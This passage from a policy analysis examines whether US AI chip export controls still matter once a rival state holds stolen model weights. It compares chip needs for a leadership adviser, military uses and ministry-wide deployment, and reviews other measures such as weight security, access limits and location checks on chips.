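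A sanctioned state without a chip industry, by contrast, could have an R of zero if the controls worked perfectly, and a threshold of one chip would then deny it an adviser. The difficulty is meeting the study's third condition, that the computers be controllable. To assess this, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart looked at features such as a machine's size and price, how many were in use, and how much the buyer depended on the manufacturer. A typical supercomputer maker in the early 1990s sold a few large machines to known customers and sent its own staff to install and maintain them. Nvidia's chips number in the millions, and resellers handle many of them. Nvidia refuses to service smuggled servers, which gives the controls some force, but much less than the ability to stop the sale would.

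The test is also harder to apply to building new models than to running one, because research doesn't need a fixed amount of computing power that could be compared with a threshold. Export controls may slow this work without making it impossible.

### Controls on the model itself

The June 2026 directive that Woodward and Rogoyski describe required licences for foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, and it didn't depend on chips.

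Such a control can affect even the smallest user. The company needed a licence to answer a single question that a foreign minister typed into a browser, although the answer took only a few seconds on chips in an American data centre. For a leadership that relies on a foreign company's service, the directive was therefore a much greater threat than any limit on TPP. It also departed from how BIS had usually treated hosted software. According to the Wiley summary, the bureau had long held that foreigners who use a program on an American server but cannot download it are not receiving an export.

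The government had earlier tried to control model weights as well as access to a service. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025, required a licence for the weights of certain advanced closed models but did not cover models whose developers had published the weights. BIS never enforced the rule, and the November 2026 rule removed the entry for model weights from the control list, as Morrison Foerster notes.

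Restoring that entry would make it harder for an American company to send its weights to a foreign data centre, which might leave fewer places to steal them from. But thieves would ignore a licence requirement, and an American one couldn't have kept K3 from anyone because its developer is Chinese.

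## Weighing the case for chip controls after the weights are gone

Supporters and critics of chip controls argue about armies, companies and whole economies. They seldom discuss an adviser that serves a few hundred people, which uses far fewer chips. Some of their best arguments can therefore be right but have little to do with the adviser.

### Minimum need and total capacity

In January 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs a US House committee on China, wrote that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek improve models that the Chinese military later used. Nvidia replied that China's own chips already cover every military need, with "millions to spare", according to The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, so it benefits if people believe this.

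Nvidia's claim is about the minimum number of chips that a particular use requires. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that supports the controls, focuses on total capacity. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from the AI chips produced in 2026. The range depends on which number format the chips use. IFP expects that lead to let American companies train more models, answer more queries and use more computing power on each query.

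Both claims can be true. Suppose controls halved China's stock from 2.8 million H100-equivalents to 1.4 million. An adviser running on a thousand chips would still need 2,500 H100-equivalents, and its share of the stock would rise from 0.09% to 0.18%. The leader's staff would notice no difference, but everyone else in the country would have half as much computing power.

The claim that there are "millions to spare" is harder to believe, because Huawei will probably make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Chinese companies are short of them. The army could take chips from a company, but they wouldn't be spare, because the company has customers waiting.

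Smuggling also matters far more to the American lead in computing power than to the adviser. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) calculates that if the United States banned all exports and nobody smuggled any chips, it would gain 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026. If smugglers took an assumed 4% of American chips, the ratio would fall to 11.7. China would then get about 276,000 B300-equivalents from smugglers, on top of the 167,000 it would make itself. The smuggled chips would greatly help a Chinese laboratory competing with OpenAI, but an adviser that runs on a thousand chips wouldn't need them, because China would already make 167 times that many.

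### How many agents a state can run, and what they can build

Hendrycks and colleagues give the broadest reason to care about total capacity. They compare a large collection of capable AI agents to a skilled workforce, so a country with money for chips can turn capital into labour. A rival with a thousand chips could run only about 1,400 such agents continuously if they used Kimi K2.6 with long inputs. That would be enough to advise a cabinet, but it would be a very small workforce for a country.

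Somala adds in *Ban the H20* that inference capacity affects how fast a country develops its next model. A laboratory with more of it can run more AI researchers at once, each designing experiments and learning from the results. These researchers help build a better model, which then does better research, so a small early lead could grow. This is probably the best argument for keeping chip controls after a theft, because it concerns what the rival can build with the stolen model. It holds whether ideas or experiments are the bottleneck in AI research, since agents need chips to think of ideas and laboratories need chips to test them.

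Somala, who once worked for the House committee that Moolenaar chairs, also gives reasons to doubt that controls can limit inference. Memory speed, which limits how fast a model writes, has improved less between chip generations than arithmetic speed has. Somala suggests that a chip one generation old might deliver 60 to 70% of the current generation's inference performance. If China had one-fifteenth as much hardware as the United States but used it 30 times as efficiently, it could run twice as much inference.

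That last calculation assumes that American companies don't adopt the same efficient methods, even though DeepSeek has published many of its own. The 60 to 70% figure also looks too high for the largest models, since Nvidia's H200 ran Kimi K3 far more slowly than the GB300 in SemiAnalysis' tests. IFP finds that the H200's performance per dollar is nearly equal to that of Blackwell chips for many inference tasks, but up to five times worse for the tasks that suit Blackwell best. Older chips are therefore good enough for a ministry's smaller model but less useful for running thousands of AI researchers on a very large one.

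American policy treats the two kinds of chip differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said Washington would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China (Tao, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, 2026).

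China's dependence on American chips is clearer for training. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) reports that Chinese developers used American hardware to train 100 of the 103 models they created in 2024. It proposes renting out chips in American data centres instead of selling them, so that the supplier can vet its customers and stop a forbidden training run. That could restrict a foreign laboratory, but not an adviser running on a government's own machines.

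### Leaks, efficiency and Chinese chipmaking

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling and better algorithms are weakening the controls. Leaks can be very large. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* reports that an industry source told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked firms outside China while the rules were unclear.

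A single smuggled crate can be enough for an adviser, because it can hold a working server. Export controls can still greatly reduce China's total computing power despite smuggling. IFP calculates that under a ban with smuggling, the United States would add 11.7 times as much new computing power as China. Legal sales of a cut-down Blackwell chip would reduce that ratio to about 4, even in a conservative case.

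Efficiency gains also affect the two quantities differently. If a new method halves the computing needed for each answer, the adviser needs half as many chips for a heavy workload, and a control meant to keep a rival below the original number becomes less effective. But if both countries adopt the method, the one with ten times as many chips can still run ten times as many agents. Chatham House cites DeepSeek, which built a highly competitive model cheaply despite the controls. This shows that a rival can reach a given level with fewer chips, but it is little evidence of who would be ahead if both sides used the same methods.

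Chatham House also argues that how much a country benefits from AI will depend on how quickly its people and companies adopt it, rather than on whether it trains the best model. This partly supports the controls, because wide adoption takes a great deal of inference, and a country short of chips can provide less of it.

A different objection is that the controls help China's chipmakers. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that cutting Nvidia off from China gives Chinese companies a reason to replace its chips and a market for their own. For example, after American restrictions stopped Huawei from using a Taiwanese factory, the company moved production of its Ascend chips to mainland China and then developed new versions.

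IFP replies that Huawei is short of manufacturing capacity rather than customers. By the estimates it cites, only 5 to 20% of Huawei's Ascend chips come out of the factory usable, compared with probably 60 to 80% of Nvidia's Blackwells. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's sales don't reduce Huawei's. The Chinese government can also create demand by decree. It has told data centres to buy over half their chips from Chinese producers, according to *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026).

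CSIS, another Washington think tank, notes that China set up a state semiconductor fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a priority in its 2015 industrial plan, years before the first controls on AI chips. But after the United States restricted exports to the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE, in 2018, and Huawei, in 2019, self-sufficiency became a top national security priority, with over 100 billion dollars in government support. ITIF is therefore probably right that American pressure strengthened the effort. But selling more chips now wouldn't necessarily weaken it, because China's leaders know that Washington could cut them off again.

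Chinese chipmakers are trying to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold, according to Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*. China's leaders don't need the extra chips for their own AI adviser. The chips could matter more to a small sanctioned state, if Huawei ever had some left to export.

### From armies to cabinets

Nvidia's statement was about military uses, and Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, makes the best case against it. He draws on a study of thousands of Chinese military procurement documents. They include requests for drone swarms, satellite-targeting algorithms, and systems to support operational and strategic decisions, some of which would anticipate an adversary's moves. He argues that fusing sensor data, running large language models and supporting decisions "all require advanced compute".

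The documents also cast doubt on an earlier argument by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that China's military would avoid American chips because "they simply can't rely on it", reported in Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia's Huang Says China's Military Unlikely to Use US AI Chips* (2025). Bresnick finds clear evidence that the military is trying to get these chips, and a congressional commission came to the same conclusion in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026).

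An army may ask for Nvidia chips because it prefers their better software, not because it needs them. Bresnick doesn't estimate how many chips any of these systems would take, and grants that several uses, especially in computer vision, may not need advanced ones. The shortage Bresnick describes would mainly limit how broadly the military can deploy its tools.

Strategic decision support is close to what a leadership adviser does, but an army may need it in many more places. An enemy might cut the links to a central server, so 2,000 headquarters might each need their own. At 16 Ascend 950PRs per server, that would take 32,000 chips, or about 4% of the 950PRs Huawei should make in 2026. A cabinet needs servers at only one or two sites, so Nvidia's point about minimum need is easier to defend for a country's leaders than for its armed forces.

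A chip shortage elsewhere could still affect a leader's adviser if the adviser relied on intelligence that other AI systems had to process first. Suppose an intelligence agency used a model the size of Kimi K3 to read the transcripts of 100 million phone calls a day, at 1,500 tokens each, and write a 100-token summary of each call. At Huawei's published speeds for its 910C, adjusted for K3's size, this would take about 1,200 chips. If Huawei's software ran at a fifth of those speeds, it would take 6,000, or 1.4% of the 910Cs Huawei should make this year. China could spare either number, though transcribing the calls would require additional chips.

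American chips can also help an army that never owns them. DeepSeek trains its models on American hardware, and those models appear repeatedly in the procurement documents. Moolenaar (2026), of the House Select Committee on China, makes the same complaint. According to Nvidia records that Moolenaar quoted, the full training of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million hours on H800s, or about 1,300 chips running for 90 days. That excludes earlier experiments, but it is not much more hardware than a large adviser uses. Once DeepSeek had published the model, no chip control could take it away from the army. Controls might have delayed the model, and Bresnick calls them a delaying tactic that gives the Pentagon time.

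### Competition for chips inside the rival state

China's companies are short of computing power. In November 2026, users reported that DeepSeek had capped daily use by non-paying customers and cut off their long conversations (Lim, 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*). Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*).

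The Chinese government already decides who gets some of the scarce chips. A newspaper report reprinted on Magzter described officials giving Huawei priority by intervening in how SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, distributes its output. Tom's Hardware's *China officials overseeing allocation of high-end AI chips, prioritizing homegrown options* says that they also oversee the allocation of the remaining high-end chips. A leader's office would therefore hardly have to compete for a few hundred of them.

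American controls are only one cause of the shortage. Demand for AI has grown quickly everywhere, American companies have run short of chips too, and China's government restricts imports of some chips that Washington allows. So DeepSeek's caps alone can't show how much difference the controls make.

Chip controls raise the price of computing for everyone whose needs come after the leader's. Huang (2026), in *China's AI data center token costs hinge on access to advanced GPUs*, reports an analysis which found that restricted access to high-end chips adds more to the cost of producing tokens in China than any other factor. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, gives a black-market price of 2.8 million dollars for a B300 "rack", presumably a server with eight chips. Over four years of constant use, that is about 10 dollars an hour per chip before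 electricity, compared with a retail rental price of 3 dollars elsewhere. Chinese AI companies must choose between passing such costs on, which rations computing, and keeping prices low to win customers, as The Business Times describes in *The AI token takeover in China* (2026).

What the shortage costs a ministry depends on how its staff use AI. Suppose the government wanted to serve a million officials with K3:

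| Use per official | Output tokens a day | B300s needed | Share of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular use as a chatbot | 100,000 | 9,000 | about 1% |
| Agents working around the clock | 5 million | 450,000 | about 60% |

These figures scale up the middle case, in which 200 people need 90 chips. The percentages count each B300 as 2.5 H100-equivalents and leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. China has enough chips to give every official a good chatbot, but not enough to give each of them a team of agents while also supplying its companies and laboratories.

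Ministries may be able to use chips that others leave idle. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) reports that some of China's less advanced computing capacity is underused because of incompatible software and poor scheduling. A Shanghai network executive quoted in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* called the coexistence of surplus and shortage "the real problem". One analyst told Tao that chips from Huawei and another Chinese company, Cambricon, can already handle many inference tasks. A tax office could sort letters with a small model running on such chips, if it had engineers who could make the software work.

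Whether the shortage slows a state's use of good advice depends on what the advice asks people to do. If the adviser recommends lowering a tariff or accepting a ceasefire, the leader can act on it without anybody else using AI. If it recommends checking all the software in the electricity grid for flaws, the state may want tens of thousands of agents, and a shortage would delay the work or leave more of it to human programmers. Governments have always carried out large programmes with people alone, so a state short of chips can still act, but it loses some of the speed that AI could add. Nobody seems to have measured how much.

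A chip shortage can also affect the leader by limiting the models that the country's laboratories can train. Tao cites a CNBC report that tighter access to chips, together with limits on distillation, could widen the gap between the best Chinese and American models through 2027. Even a leader who can claim the first thousand chips in the country can't use a better model if its laboratories haven't had the chips to train it.

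### What other controls could stop

Governments and AI companies have other ways to keep a rival from using advanced AI. The table compares what each method could do about a leadership adviser.

| Measure | What it could stop | Effect once the rival has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights | Theft of a closed model | None on that model, though it can protect later ones |
| Limiting access to models | Use of a foreign company's service, and distillation | None on the copy, though it can slow work on a successor |
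| Controls on memory and chipmaking tools | Growth in the rival's own chip production | Slows training and wide use, but leaves enough chips for an adviser |
| Location checks on chips | Use of smuggled servers, even single ones | Can still work, but only on chips that have the checks |

Protecting weights is the only one of these measures that could keep China's leaders from using a stolen model, and it has to be in place before the theft. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that companies must guard against their own staff as well as hackers, without slowing research too much. Even with perfect security, a rival could still use the best open-weight model, so security helps the defender only to the extent that the closed model is better.

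Limits on access also have to come before a state has its own copy of the weights. Chatham House proposes restricting who can use a model, what they can ask and on what scale. That would affect a leader who relies on a foreign chatbot, and it could hinder distillation, which American companies were already trying to stop in November 2026, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. A state that has the weights can ask its copy whatever it likes and use it to teach a new model.

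People who disagree about selling chips often agree about chipmaking tools. ITIF wants to keep the controls on advanced lithography machines, because "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". IFP also wants to ban all exports to China of the older immersion machines that can make AI chips, and to enforce the memory controls more strictly. IFP expected China's own high-bandwidth memory to be enough for about 275,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026. Tighter controls would hurt Chinese laboratories far more than they would hurt an adviser to the country's leaders. If they cut that supply by 90%, the remaining 27,500 chips could still run 39 advisers like the middle case, at 700 chips each.

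Location checks are the most promising way to stop a sanctioned state from running a smuggled server. A trusted computer sends the chip a signal and measures how long the reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers a computer in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres of it. A chip in Beijing would take more than 25 milliseconds to answer. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this method to locate a chip to within tens to hundreds of kilometres, and suggest that the chip could switch itself off in the wrong country. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require companies to verify the locations of AI chips.

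But an adviser that handles secrets would probably run on a network with no outside connection, so its chips could not respond to the check. The check would work only if the chips also needed regular permission to keep running, another feature that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. Officials would then have to shut down chips that failed to report, including those of honest customers with broken connections. A state could also try to break this lock, which might be worth a great deal of effort if its leaders relied on a single locked server. None of this would affect servers already in use without the lock, or any that the state bought from Huawei.
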